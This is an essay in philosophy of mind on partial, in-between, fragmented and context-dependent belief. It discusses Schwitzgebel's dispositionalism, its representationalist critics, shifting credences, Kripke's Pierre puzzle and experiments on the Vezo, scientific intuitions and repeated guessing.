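One of Schwitzgebel's main examples is Geraldine, whose teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. This table compares her with someone who fully believes that Adam smokes it. The last row is an addition to Schwitzgebel's example.

| Stereotypical response | What Geraldine does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting it to a friend over lunch | She sincerely denies it, and deplores the friend's parenting because his daughter uses drugs | No |
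| Sharing her husband's worries about Adam | She sincerely defends Adam | No |
| Feeling suspicious when Adam slouches in late with bloodshot eyes | She feels afraid and suspicious | Yes |
| Doubting Adam when he denies it | She sees through his denials | Yes |
| Telling her therapist | She does in some moods and takes it back in others | Partly |
| Telling Adam's headteacher | She would keep quiet even if she were sure, because the school might expel him | Excused |

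Geraldine is confident on both occasions, in opposite directions, so a credence of 0.5 doesn't describe her, even though she scores two and a half out of five without the excused response. Someone with a credence of 0.5 is unsure. She would tell the friend that she didn't know, and she would still be wondering when Adam came home. If we offered Geraldine the engineer's choice between a bet on the claim and a draw from an urn, she might be indifferent at 5 red balls out of 100 over lunch and at 95 at two in the morning. A credence of 0.5 predicts 50 on each occasion, which matches the average but is far from both answers.

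The score also doesn't show which dispositions are missing. A mother who readily told everyone that Adam smoked, but never felt suspicious or doubted his denials, could get the same score as Geraldine. The score depends, too, on which dispositions are counted. Rowbottom asks how anyone could measure a proportion of dispositions when there may be infinitely many. Schwitzgebel means the proportion only as a rough guide, and lets whoever is describing the person judge which dispositions matter.

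On this view, whether we should say that someone believes something depends on why we want to know. Schwitzgebel describes a child who remembers for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We could reasonably tell her teacher that she believes it, since she will get the date right. Saying the same to someone who wanted to know how well she understood the history could mislead them. Her state of mind is the same in both conversations, but the best short description of it changes.

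Rowbottom argues that we can describe people like Geraldine without in-between belief if we allow credences that are highly sensitive to context.

### Judging without fully believing

Sincerely judging a claim to be true is a central part of the stereotype of believing it, but not the only part. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks that a person can make this judgement without fully believing the claim. He imagines Kaipeng, whom the Stoics have convinced that death is not bad. Kaipeng sincerely judges this whenever he thinks about it. But he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. He also regrets the deaths of good people partly for their own sake, and tries to stay alive for reasons that go beyond duty.

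Schwitzgebel compares such people to his computer, which is stable except when he has recently printed something. He could tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that it is stable, but he shouldn't tell that to a friend who wants to print her dissertation. Once he has said when it crashes, nobody needs to ask whether it is really stable. An intellectualist would reject the comparison because she thinks "believes" refers to the judgement itself. Schwitzgebel needs his pragmatic argument to answer her.

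A person can have an in-between belief even when their words and actions don't conflict. Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper describes how he was gradually forgetting the phone number of his last apartment in Berkeley. At first he could recite it easily, then only with some effort, and by the time he wrote the paper, only with a prompt. He expected that he would later be able only to pick it out from a list, and eventually not even that. As with Lucille and Gretl's name, a single credence doesn't describe this, even one that falls over time. It would also be odd to pick a moment when he stopped believing that this was his old number.

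Rowbottom objects that even someone who knows a name perfectly well can't produce it when blind drunk, so on this view every belief would fall somewhere between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel can reply that drunkenness excuses the failure, since he already excuses people who have blacked out.

### Stored representations

Representationalists think there is more to find out about the phone number. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, distinguish whether a mind still stores information from how easily it can retrieve it. Access comes in degrees, even if storage is a yes-or-no matter. Tests with different prompts could show whether Schwitzgebel had lost the number or only had trouble retrieving it. On their view, Geraldine stores two beliefs, that Adam smokes marijuana and that he doesn't, and has both even while she is working and thinking about neither.

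Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main complaint is that dispositions describe behaviour without explaining it. A glass doesn't break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. In the same way, a disposition to fetch beer won't get Joe out of his chair until some mental event triggers it, and they think this event is the activation of a representation. Schwitzgebel could reply that beliefs don't cause anything, but that would conflict with his view that people draw conclusions from their beliefs, since drawing a conclusion is a causal process. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also criticise Egan, Elga and Rayo for not saying what the fragments are. Without that, they think, these versions of fragmentation only restate the data.

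Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support their view with a 1956 study in which Bruner and colleagues had people sort playing cards. Those told to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than those told to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts. The two instructions cover the same cards, but the second group had to turn each "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say a dispositionalist can report this difference but can't explain it.

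Other experiments suggest that people process representations unconsciously. After reading "doctor", people recognise "nurse" as a word faster than they recognise "tree". Reverberi and colleagues showed people sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", followed by a 3 that they couldn't consciously see. The unseen 3 made them respond faster to an 8. An unseen 8 didn't make them respond faster to a 3, so they seem to have drawn the inference only in the direction the sentence allows.

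A third group of findings concerns how attitudes change. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite the experiment in which people came to like a dull task after accepting $1 to praise it, and another in which people ranked items such as household appliances and then chose between two they had ranked about equally. Afterwards they ranked the chosen item higher and the other lower. Lieberman and colleagues found this shift even in people with amnesia, who can't form new conscious memories. In the "sleeper effect", a claim that someone dismissed because of its source becomes more persuasive over time. It isn't clear why a disposition would grow stronger if the person never exercised it.

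These results are good evidence that people use structured representations when they think, but weaker evidence that believing a claim always consists in storing a representation of it. The card-sorters were following instructions they had just heard, and the "doctor" experiment tested how people recognise words. The sleeper effect is more relevant because it involves a lasting attitude that changes while the person isn't using it.

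### Schwitzgebel's answer

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, accepts that internal structures explain what people do, but denies that we should define belief by one simple theory of those structures. Something inside an extravert must explain why she enjoys parties, but nobody thinks it has to be a switch set to "E". He allows that a stored representation might turn out to accompany every belief, just as scientists might discover an E switch. But he considers this unproven, and his definition of belief doesn't depend on it.

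The two definitions can give different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts. Mandelbaum thinks that if someone tells you dogs are made of paper, you will believe it, even though you reject it at once, because your mind stores the claim and it starts to influence your thinking. Schwitzgebel would say you don't believe it, because you aren't disposed to act or reason as if dogs were made of paper.

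The reverse can happen with a claim that someone has never considered. A person who believes that there are eight planets is immediately ready to act and reason as if there were fewer than 127, so a dispositionalist can say that she already believes there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would ask whether she has stored that claim or has to infer it, and would expect an inference to take longer, other things being equal. They admit that response times alone can't settle the matter, since retrieving a rarely used password may take longer than making an easy inference.

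Schwitzgebel also thinks that we don't need to attribute contradictory beliefs to people. If we say that a man believes both that women are as intelligent as men and that they aren't, we still have to explain when he acts like an egalitarian and when he acts like a sexist. Schwitzgebel argues that this explanation already describes the man's dispositions, so attributing two beliefs to him adds nothing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would reply that the two beliefs identify what causes each pattern of behavior.

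The dispute could affect how psychologists do research. They often use questionnaires to study people's values, for example by asking how important power is to them. Schwitzgebel points out that this measures what people say, which may be a poor guide to how they live. On his view, parents who say their children's happiness matters more than good grades could be wrong about their own beliefs.

Developmental psychologists also disagree about when children learn that objects continue to exist out of sight. Those who favour an early age tend to reject some tests as too hard, and those who favour a later age tend to reject others as too easy. Schwitzgebel expects equally good tests to give different ages, because children acquire the relevant dispositions gradually. But a representationalist could expect the same result if children first store the information and only later learn to use it in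 every test.

### Beliefs without a stereotype

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that the label "in-between" groups together cases that need different explanations. Someone who needs a prompt to remember an old friend's name has trouble accessing a belief. Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religion in debates, has contradictory beliefs. For Juliet and Ben, who drove towards the closed bridge, they suggest that one response comes from conscious processing and the other from processing outside consciousness. They cite blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can navigate around objects they say they can't see.

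Moore and Botterill also argue that most beliefs have no stereotype. Socrates believed that his cup contained hemlock, but he still drank it. Someone who believes it is 6.30 a.m. may jump out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep, depending on what she wants. They can find hardly any stereotypical disposition for the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, except saying so when one wants to be informative. They conclude that the content of a belief combines with other mental states in endless ways, whereas a trait such as greed has a characteristic effect on behaviour.

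Schwitzgebel has a partial reply. He isn't trying to define belief in purely behavioural terms, so he can include dispositions that depend on desires, such as getting up at 6.30 if one wants to catch an early train. The belief about Napoleon also involves more than speech, since someone who has it will infer that Napoleon died on an island and be surprised to read that he died in Paris. Schwitzgebel says we can even think of suitable dispositions for the belief that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard, although nobody may have considered that idea before.

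But we can do this only because we understand the claim and can work out what would follow if it were true. We don't have a picture of the typical custard believer the way we do of a hot-tempered person. This supports Moore and Botterill's point that a belief's content comes first and explains which dispositions go with it, but it doesn't show that the content must be stored as a separate representation.

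They also grant Schwitzgebel that there may be no clear answer about what a person really believes, because a representation may affect only some mental systems or only rare situations. But they think there are still facts to discover about the representation after we have listed everything the person is disposed to do. For Schwitzgebel, those might be interesting facts about the mind, but they wouldn't settle any remaining question about belief.

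### Delusion as a test

A person with the Capgras delusion says that an impostor has replaced someone close to him, often his wife. He may say this with conviction yet never report the real person missing. Gregory Currie suggested that such people imagine the replacement and mistake their imagining for a belief. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie used Schwitzgebel's account to argue that delusions are beliefs after all. Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, argues that the account doesn't support their conclusion.

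Bayne and Pacherie tried to excuse the missing responses. A man might avoid the police because he expects them to have him committed to a psychiatric hospital. Tumulty agrees that this could excuse him, at least if he thinks he couldn't look for his wife from there. But Bayne and Pacherie also appealed to abnormal experiences and disrupted motivation, and she thinks these often remove a disposition rather than block it. A friend who won't discuss your surprise party in front of you is still disposed to discuss it elsewhere, but a man who has kept a vow of silence for twenty years may no longer be disposed to talk at all. In the same way, a patient who can't keep in mind that his wife is in danger lacks part of what it takes to believe that someone has kidnapped her.

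The evidence Tumulty reviews varies widely between patients. In one study, 96 of 100 people with persecutory delusions said they had done something in the past month to protect themselves from the supposed threat. In another, 40% of 79 patients said they had not acted on their main delusion in the past month. Interviewers also presented patients with possible contradictions to their delusions. Tumulty would expect a believer to explain the contradiction away in a manner that fitted the delusion, but only one of 79 patients did so, while 54 ignored it and 20 changed how convinced they were. In two studies of the Capgras delusion, about 30% of patients had friendly feelings towards the supposed impostor. One man was grateful to his absent wife for arranging such a nice substitute.

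On Schwitzgebel's account, some delusions are beliefs and others are not clearly beliefs. Someone who avoids places where he expects his persecutors to attack him fits the stereotype of a believer fairly well. The grateful husband lacks the fear and the urge to search that we would expect, and no obvious excuse explains both absences. We might still say he "believes" his wife is gone if this wouldn't mislead anyone. But Tumulty points out that Bayne and Pacherie wanted to show Currie was wrong, and a convenient way of talking can't do that. A dispositionalist would have to say the husband "imagines" it if that word misled people less.

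### Whether "in-between" says anything

Schwitzgebel's description of Geraldine contains plenty of information, much more than the label "in-between." The label gives us reason not to assume that she will act like a typical believer or a typical disbeliever, but we can't use it to predict what she will do next. Applying the label alone is closer to declining to attribute a belief than to reporting a finding about her mind.

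Schwitzgebel can often say more than that a belief is in-between by identifying a familiar pattern. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she correctly uses words such as "anarquista" as masculine when they refer to men. Schwitzgebel expects her to accept the rule whenever she isn't thinking of an exception. This prediction about when each response will appear is testable, but it comes from the idea that she hasn't connected the rule with the exceptions she knows, rather than from the idea of in-between belief.

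A fragmentationist makes the stronger prediction that Geraldine's responses should come in coherent groups. Suppose she has one belief state for talking about parenting with friends and another for dealing with Adam late at night. If he phones during lunch with a friend to borrow the car, she should agree without worrying that he might be high. If he asks at two in the morning, she should refuse. If she refuses at lunch because he might be high, then immediately tells her friend that he never touches drugs, the two proposed belief states don't explain what she does. Schwitzgebel's description is compatible with either result.

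Fragmentation is less useful for the case of the forgotten phone number. An access table could give each prompt its own row, and the number could disappear from one row after another over the years. But the rows wouldn't represent conflicting pictures of the world, and a list of the prompts that still worked would be just as informative.

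## The view that belief varies with the situation or with the speaker

Geraldine denies over lunch that her son smokes marijuana, but at two in the morning she is afraid that he does. The claim that her belief depends on context could mean several things. Her credence that he smokes may be higher at night than at lunch. She may take some possibilities seriously at night and ignore them at lunch. Or her state of mind may stay the same all day, while the word "believes" refers to something different when her husband uses it than when her friend does.

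### Kaipeng in the barracks and on the battlefield

On the shifting view, a person's credences can change sharply with her situation. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* applies this view to Kaipeng, the convinced Stoic who trembles in battle. Kaipeng may have little confidence in the barracks that death is bad, but on the battlefield he is nearly sure of it.

Rowbottom describes two ways this could happen. The more common one involves conditional credences, which are how confident someone is in a claim assuming something else is true. Sitting in his office, Rowbottom is confident that nobody is outside the door. But he also has a high credence that somebody is there if he hears a knock, and he would use that credence if he heard one. Similarly, Kaipeng might have credence 0.1 that death is bad if his own death isn't imminent, and 0.9 if it is. When he sees where he is and concludes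 that he may be about to die, he starts to use the 0.9.

The change in Kaipeng's credence doesn't require a second belief state. If he thinks in the barracks that there is a 1% chance he is about to die, his overall credence that death is bad is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108. When he becomes certain that he is about to die, it rises to 0.9. His credences are coherent throughout. He oddly treats the nearness of death as evidence that death is bad, and Rowbottom accepts that Kaipeng isn't ideally rational.

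The other way is for a mood or emotion to change the credence directly, without new information. The noise and smoke of the battlefield might frighten Kaipeng, and the fear might raise his confidence that death is bad. Rowbottom thinks this explanation seems more natural for Antonio, whose religious faith comes and goes. Antonio may be a believer when the birth of a child fills him with wonder, an agnostic when he is mowing the lawn, and an atheist when the church gossips have intruded on him at home.

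Information and mood can also change a person's confidence together. In another of Rowbottom's examples, Marcus tells his flatmate that he will kiss Cleopatra on their first date. She doesn't look the way he expected, and he is nervous for no clear reason, so he loses his confidence. A few hours later he is at home looking at her photos, as confident as before about the next date. Chan and Rowbottom (2019), in *Self-deception and shifting degrees of belief*, extend the idea to self-deceivers, whose credences about the sensitive subject may be very unstable.

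### Juliet on the lawnmower

Schwitzgebel objects that the shifting view can't describe a person's overall attitude. Suppose Juliet, the professor whose reactions to black students conflict with her sincere belief in equality, is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. We don't need to know what she is doing to say what she believes, as we would to say whether she is jogging. Rowbottom replies that her credence could stay the same while she mows, washes up and sleeps, and change only when something triggers it, such as meeting a black student.

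Daniel Hutto objected that shifting credences are hard to reconcile with the idea that beliefs are dispositions. But credences can be dispositions too, and dispositions can be gained and lost. Rowbottom points out that an early draft of Schwitzgebel's paper gave the example of twigs, which become fragile when frozen.

Schwitzgebel's other objection is harder to answer. When Juliet accepts the conclusion of the essay on racial equality but undervalues the essay, she seems to have both attitudes at once. Rowbottom replies that she might be wrong about her own credence, which could be low even as she judges the conclusion true. Alternatively, her credence might be rising and falling too fast for anyone to notice, since we can't measure what happens in an instant.

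If Juliet's credence in equality is low even while she defends it, it hasn't shifted, and Rowbottom's first reply amounts to saying that her conduct shows what she believes. The second reply keeps the shift but makes it very hard to test, because a rapid enough series of changes would fit any conflict in her behaviour. Rowbottom argues only that shifting is a serious possibility in these cases, and he thinks it most plausible when a person's information or emotional state changes a great deal.

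Kaipeng's fear in battle is that sort of change, but fear can make people tremble without changing what they believe. If his credence has risen to 0.9, he should also find the Stoics' arguments less convincing than he did in the barracks, and stop telling his comrades not to mind dying. If he still recites the arguments with conviction while his hands shake, his credence probably hasn't changed. He also regrets the deaths of good people, perhaps even when he is in no danger, so an account on which his belief shifts would need another trigger for that regret.

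### Beliefs that change without evidence

Antonio's faith changes with his mood, even though his mood gives him no new evidence about God. His faith could still be a belief on a view like Gendler's, which requires beliefs to respond to evidence, because a state can change whenever the evidence changes and also at other times.

Suppose that Antonio, in a moment of wonder, thanks God for a friend's recovery and then learns that she had been taking a new drug. If he becomes less confident that God healed her, he is responding to evidence, even though his mood made him so confident in the first place. While his conviction lasts, it also combines with his desires to guide what he does, since he prays because he wants his friend to stay well. On most accounts, responding to evidence and guiding action in these ways is enough for belief. If nothing he learned could affect his confidence until the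 mood passed, his conviction would look more like part of the mood.

A credence like Antonio's is still a poor guide for planning. He may have to decide whether to baptise his daughter, and he can decide only once. Rowbottom suggests that when we say what such people believe, we usually mean what they believe when they are calm. He describes a friend whose self-esteem is very low in some periods and inflated in others, but middling most of the time.

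### Ignoring a faulty clock

The philosopher Daniel Greco looks at his computer and reports without hesitation that it is 9:55, but he would refuse to bet his life on it to win a penny. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1*, Greco explains that he was certain of the time until he considered the bet. In *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)*, Clarke (2013) similarly holds that believing something outright means giving it credence 1, but that credences depend on which possibilities a person is taking seriously.

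Suppose a woman is waiting for a bus at 9:55. If she considered whether the clock was wrong, she would give that a 2% chance. If the clock is right, the bus has a 60% chance of being on time. The table shows her credences when she considers every possibility and when she ignores the possibility that the clock is wrong.

| Possibility | Considering everything | Ignoring a faulty clock |
|---|---|---|
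| The clock is right and the bus is on time | 0.588 | 0.6 |
| The clock is right and the bus is late | 0.392 | 0.4 |
| The clock is wrong | 0.02 | – |
| Total credence that the clock is right | 0.98 | 1 |

We get the right-hand column by removing the possibility that the clock is faulty and dividing each remaining number by 0.98. The bus is still one and a half times as likely to be on time as late. But her credence that the clock is right has risen to 0.98/0.98 = 1, so she now believes it outright.

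Someone then offers her Greco's bet. The stakes make her take seriously again the possibility that the clock is faulty, so her credence returns to 0.98. If she values her life at $5 million, the bet's expected value at that credence is 0.98 × $0.01 − 0.02 × $5,000,000, or about −$100,000, so she refuses.

She couldn't have used her credence of 1 to decide that the clock was worth worrying about. At that credence, she would expect to gain a penny from the bet however much she stood to lose. Something else has to make her consider the possibility again, such as the size of the stakes or another person mentioning it. In Greco's example of a board game, Scrooge offers three players a nickel each if a die lands on one of its faces. If it balances on an edge, they must give him their savings and half of their future earnings. Louie wants to play because dice never land on their edges. Huey hesitates,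 although he has learned nothing new about dice.

On Clarke's view, the woman's credence goes from 0.98 to 1 and back, while her underlying state stays fixed. *Assertion, Belief, and Context* represents that state by an ordering of possibilities, which determines what a person would rule out in each context. Some other philosophers keep the credence fixed and let the standard for belief vary. If believing something requires a credence of 0.95 in casual conversation and 0.999 when a life is at stake, a woman with a steady credence of 0.98 will believe the clock only in casual conversation.

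### Is the possibility really gone?

A one-state theorist can say that the woman has a credence of 0.98 throughout, and that she reports the time because a mistake would do little harm but refuses the bet because losing it would mean death. A single credence explained in the same way why the forager would bet on a mushroom but not eat it. So Greco and Clarke need other reasons to think that the woman's credence was ever 1.

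One of Greco's reasons comes from what people are willing to say. Someone with a ticket in a large lottery can say that it will very probably lose, or even that it has a 99% chance of losing, but it would be odd for her to say flatly that it will lose, even though she can flatly say what time it is. This makes sense if flat assertions require credence 1, because she takes the possibility of winning seriously but ignores the possibility that her clock is faulty.

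Greco also argues that people can't keep track of every remote possibility. If a friend tells you that a party starts at 8, you can rule out every other time and plan accordingly. If you later remember that it is a surprise party and that being late would spoil it, you can consider other times again and check the invitation. Someone who never ruled anything out would have to keep dividing her credence among a vast number of possibilities.

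Clarke's argument starts from the premise that people normally assert something sincerely only if they believe it. When Louie says that the die will land on a face, he and his listeners are ignoring the possibility that it will land on an edge, so he can be sincere without having ruled that out. If someone has just mentioned that possibility, the same assertion commits him to ruling it out. Clarke concludes that what it takes to believe the claim must also vary with the possibilities under discussion. He says that this conclusion is about belief itself, rather than the word "believes".

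Small precautions might show whether people drop these possibilities. Suppose that missing the bus would cost the woman $10, and checking her phone takes effort she values at 5 cents. If her credence that the clock is right is 0.98, checking saves her 0.02 × $10 = 20 cents on average, so she should check. If she is ignoring the possibility that the clock is wrong, she won't check. Laziness could produce the same result, so we would need to compare this with what she does when somebody has just mentioned a 2% risk.

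*Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, a later paper, rejects Clarke's appeal to context. Without some such appeal, equating belief with certainty implies that we have almost no beliefs. In *Are Credences Different From Beliefs?* (Clarke and Staffel 2024), Staffel argues that we have to distinguish mental states from the models that represent them. For the woman at the bus stop, for example, the change from 0.98 to 1 might be a change in her mind or only a change in which possibilities our model of it includes.

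Even if people do ignore possibilities, ignoring unlikely ones can explain only small changes in credence. Removing possibilities with a total credence of 2% can't move any other credence by more than 2 percentage points. Kaipeng's credence that death is bad could rise from 0.1 to 0.9 only if he stopped considering about 89% of what he had thought possible, because 0.1/0.11 is about 0.9. The agent whose credence in rain is 0.7 at the office and 0.5 at home would have to ignore possibilities with a total credence of 40% when she got home. People may sometimes ignore that much, but someone who overlooks the chance that a clock is faulty is ignoring a much less likely possibility.

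### Pierre and the two Londons

The idea that only the word "believes" changes is easiest to see in Saul Kripke's 1979 puzzle about Pierre. Pierre, who speaks only French, has heard wonderful things about a city called Londres, and sincerely says "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, but never realises that the city they call London is Londres. He now sincerely says in English that London is not pretty, and he stands by what he said in French.

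Kripke relied on his principle that sincere assent on reflection shows belief, and a second principle that a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. Together they imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that it isn't. Yet he has made no mistake in logic. He could be a brilliant logician and never find the contradiction, because he is missing a fact about geography. Kripke asked whether Pierre believes that London is pretty, and did not claim to have an answer.

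In 1989, Mark Crimmins and John Perry proposed that belief reports leave something unstated, much as remarks about the weather do. When someone on the phone says that it's raining, she usually means that it is raining where she is, although she doesn't mention a place. On Crimmins and Perry's account, Pierre has two notions of London, which work rather like two files on the same city. A report about what he believes also concerns one of these notions, and the conversation determines which one.

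Suppose an old classmate, explaining why Pierre used to dream of visiting Londres, says, "Pierre believes that London is pretty." His landlady, explaining why he never goes for a stroll, says, "Pierre doesn't believe that London is pretty." The classmate is talking about the notion of London that Pierre formed in France, while the landlady is talking about the one he formed on her street. They are both right, just as two people on the phone can both be right when one says it's raining and the other says it isn't.

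This view explains why the two reports about Pierre's beliefs don't conflict, but it doesn't supply the facts about him. We already knew that he thinks about one city in two unconnected ways, and what he would say and do in each language. Those facts leave little to ask about what he really believes.

Pierre doesn't need two belief states, either. He has a consistent picture of a world with two cities, one pretty and one ugly, and he can use all of it at once. He might complain about London and plan a holiday in Londres in the same conversation. Lewis had to give up some of his beliefs about Princeton when he put them together, but Pierre can put his together without noticing a problem until someone tells him that London and Londres are the same city.

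The same approach explains much less about Juliet. A debating coach might truly say that Juliet believes in equality, and a student choosing a supervisor might truly say that she doesn't. A theory of how people use "believes" can show that these statements don't contradict each other without settling whether Juliet has a credence that shifts, two belief states, or one belief and some bad habits.

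### A different contextual view

Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, also calls her view contextual. She thinks that different conflicts between words and behaviour need different explanations, but she isn't saying that the meaning of "believes" depends on who is speaking. To find out whether someone has a contrary belief, she asks how they would act and feel if they had it, given what they want.

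Albahari applies this test to two visitors to the glass walkway at the Grand Canyon, both of whom sincerely judge it to be safe. Sally hesitates and feels nervous, but she steps out and enjoys herself. If she believed she was in danger, she would be much more frightened, so Albahari attributes her hesitation to alief, an automatic reaction that falls short of belief. Fiona has a phobia. She says and reasons that the walkway is safe, but otherwise behaves exactly as if it were about to collapse. Albahari concludes that Fiona believes both that it is safe and that it isn't.

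Suppose a guide deciding whom to take across the walkway says that Fiona doesn't believe it is safe. On Albahari's view he is wrong, because Fiona's sincere judgement that it is safe is enough for belief. Someone who thought that "believes" varied with the speaker could say that he is right, since he only wants to know whether she will walk across. Albahari also speculates that shifting belief, where people go from believing a claim to believing its negation, is probably the rarest kind of case. The shifts Rowbottom describes can be smaller.

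### Telling a shift from two standing states

A variation on the walkway could help distinguish a shifting credence from two standing belief states. Suppose that engineers can raise a glass platform to any height and will test the glass in the evening, after Fiona has gone home. The height doesn't affect whether the glass will pass. At each height, we offer her the engineer's choice between a bet and a draw from an urn of 100 balls, but the bet now pays if the glass fails. If she is indifferent at 2 red balls both on the ground and at the top, the credence she bets with hasn't changed, however frightened she is. Suppose instead that she is indifferent at 2 on the ground and at 60 at the top.

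Halfway up, she should be moderately afraid. If fear gradually raises her credence, she should be indifferent somewhere between 2 and 60, perhaps around 30. If she has one standing belief state with a credence of 0.02 and another with a credence of 0.6, she should answer close to 2 on some trials and close to 60 on others. The average could be about 30 in both cases, so we would have to look at her individual answers. A smooth rise in her answers would be good evidence against just two states. Answers in two clusters would be weaker evidence for two states, because a single credence might jump when her fear reached a certain level.

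New information would also help distinguish one shifting credence from two belief states, as the falling barometer did with the two opinions about rain. Suppose Fiona learns on the ground that the same sheet of glass passed a harder test last week. If her credence that the glass will fail drops on the ground but not at the top, she probably has two belief states. If it drops in both places, she could have one shifting credence or two states that both changed in response to the information.

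We could also watch what else she does at the top. If her only credence that the glass will fail is now 0.6, it should guide everything she does that depends on the glass. Suppose she grips the rail because she thinks the glass is about to break, and at the same moment confidently tells her young son to join her. One credence can't explain both actions, just as it couldn't explain both Ron's good chess and his bad advice. Rowbottom could suggest that her credence is alternating very quickly, but that's hard to believe if fear drives it, since fear usually takes longer to subside than a sentence takes to say.

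## Do people's conflicting answers come from one state or several?

Fiona and Juliet are hypothetical, but psychologists and political scientists have run experiments in which real people's answers changed with the story they had just heard, the time they had to think or the money on offer. None of these experiments was designed to decide between the one-state view and fragmentation, so we have to work out what results each view predicts.

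### Two stories about a dead man

The Vezo, a fishing people on the west coast of Madagascar, go to great trouble to keep their dead relatives happy. An ancestor may appear in a dream to complain that her tomb is dirty. Yet when they wash a corpse, they use cold water because the body can't feel anything, and they yank at its tangled hair.

In *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, Astuti and Harris (2008) asked 102 people in a Vezo village what stops at death. Half heard about Rampy, who fell ill and died, and the others heard about Rapeto, an elder whose family built him a tomb. Everyone then answered seven questions about the dead man's body ("Does his heart beat or not?") and seven about his mind ("Does he miss his children or not?").

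On average, people who heard about the corpse said that 12.1 of the 14 processes had stopped, compared with 9.9 for those who heard about the tomb. The difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect. Among children aged 8 to 17, 46% of those who heard the corpse story said that everything had stopped, compared with only 4% of those who heard the tomb story. The figures for adults were 35% and 17%. Harris and Giménez had found a similar pattern among Spanish children in 2005, using conversations with a doctor and with a priest.

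A fragmentationist would expect this result if the Vezo have one belief state for handling corpses and another for dealing with ancestors. Astuti and Harris come close to saying so, since they think researchers should ask when the Vezo believe in the ancestors' power, rather than whether they do.

A one-state theorist would expect the same answers after both stories, unless the stories changed what the questions meant, which they may have. "He" could refer to the body on the bed or to the spirit at the tomb, so someone who always believes that bodies stop working and spirits live on could say that Rampy hears nothing and that Rapeto hears his family. Many people separated body from mind within a single interview. After the tomb story, 61% of children and 78% of adults said that more of the bodily processes than of the mental ones had stopped.

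If this ambiguity were the whole explanation, the story should have mattered less for the questions about the body, because "Does his heart beat?" is about a body in either story. Astuti and Harris found no significant difference of that kind, though with 102 people they could have missed one.

Each person heard only one story, so nobody in the experiment contradicted themselves. But if the two groups of children were otherwise alike, at least 42% of the children would have said after one story, but not after the other, that everything stops. This figure is rough because each group had only about 28 children. Those children might have two standing belief states, or one unsettled opinion that either story could sway. Vezo funerals are better evidence for two states, because the same community treats a dead woman as unable to feel while washing her and then, before the coffin closes, orders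 her children never to call her name again.

### Old theories under time pressure

Most children think the sun goes round the earth, because they see it move. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked what happens to such theories when people learn the scientific ones. In their experiment, published in 2012, 150 college students judged 200 statements from astronomy, genetics, evolution and other subjects. The childhood and scientific theories gave the same answer for some statements, such as "the moon orbits the earth", and different answers for others, such as "the earth orbits the sun". The students were slower and less accurate on the statements where the theories disagreed.

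Other researchers have found the same pattern with floating objects. Adults quickly judge that a wooden ball is more likely to float than a lead ball of the same size. They take longer if the wooden ball is large and the lead ball is small.

If learning replaced the old belief, the students should have done equally well on both kinds of statement, provided the statements were equally hard in other ways. A fragmentationist would predict the delay, because the childhood theory could survive alongside the scientific one and still guide quick answers. But a one-state theorist could agree that something survives and deny that it is a belief, as Gendler does with fear on the Skywalk. With a minute to think, most of these students would presumably say, and bet, that the earth orbits the sun.

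*Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* interprets the students' mistakes as a sign that people reach their intuitive knowledge first. It also cites brain-imaging studies in which reasoning about counterintuitive science increased activity in areas involved in inhibition, which fits the idea that people have to suppress an intuitive answer before giving the scientific one. But an answer can come to mind first without the person believing it, as when a student nearly calls a teacher "Mum".

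It would help to know whether a student's mistakes are consistent with each other. Suppose she denies, under time pressure, that the earth orbits the sun. If she is answering from a belief state in which the sun moves, she should also be quick to agree that the earth stays in the same place all year. If she makes only the first mistake, a leftover association between "sun" and "moves" explains her answer just as well. Average response speeds and error rates can't settle this, because they don't show which mistakes each student made.

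### Guessing twice

Averaging many people's guesses usually gives a better estimate than most of them would give alone. Steegen (2014) lists weight guessing and market predictions among the examples. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler showed in 2008 that averaging two guesses from the same person also improves the estimate. They asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they then asked half of them to guess again immediately and the rest three weeks later.

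On average, the mean of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone. A second guess made immediately gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking somebody else, and one made three weeks later gave about a third.

If people's first guesses used everything they knew, a second guess could only add error, and averaging it with the first would make the estimate worse. Suppose the first guess is 10 points too high, and the second is the first plus a random slip of 6 points up or down. The average of the two is then 13 or 7 points too high, so its expected squared error is (169 + 49)/2 = 109, compared with 100 for the first guess alone. Since averaging helped, the second guesses must have contained some information missing from the first.

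One explanation is that a person has a spread of possible answers in mind and that each guess is a draw from it. Suppose that someone's guesses are too high by b on average, that they vary around that average with variance s², and that the random errors in her two guesses have correlation r. The expected squared errors are then

one guess: b² + s²

average of two: b² + s²(1 + r)/2

If b and s are both 10, a single guess has an expected squared error of 200. If she guesses again while she still remembers her first answer, so that r = 0.8, averaging the two guesses reduces the error only to 190. If she has three weeks to forget, so that r = 0.4, it falls to 170. More guesses from her can't remove the b² of 100, so it usually helps more to ask another person, who may be wrong in a different direction.

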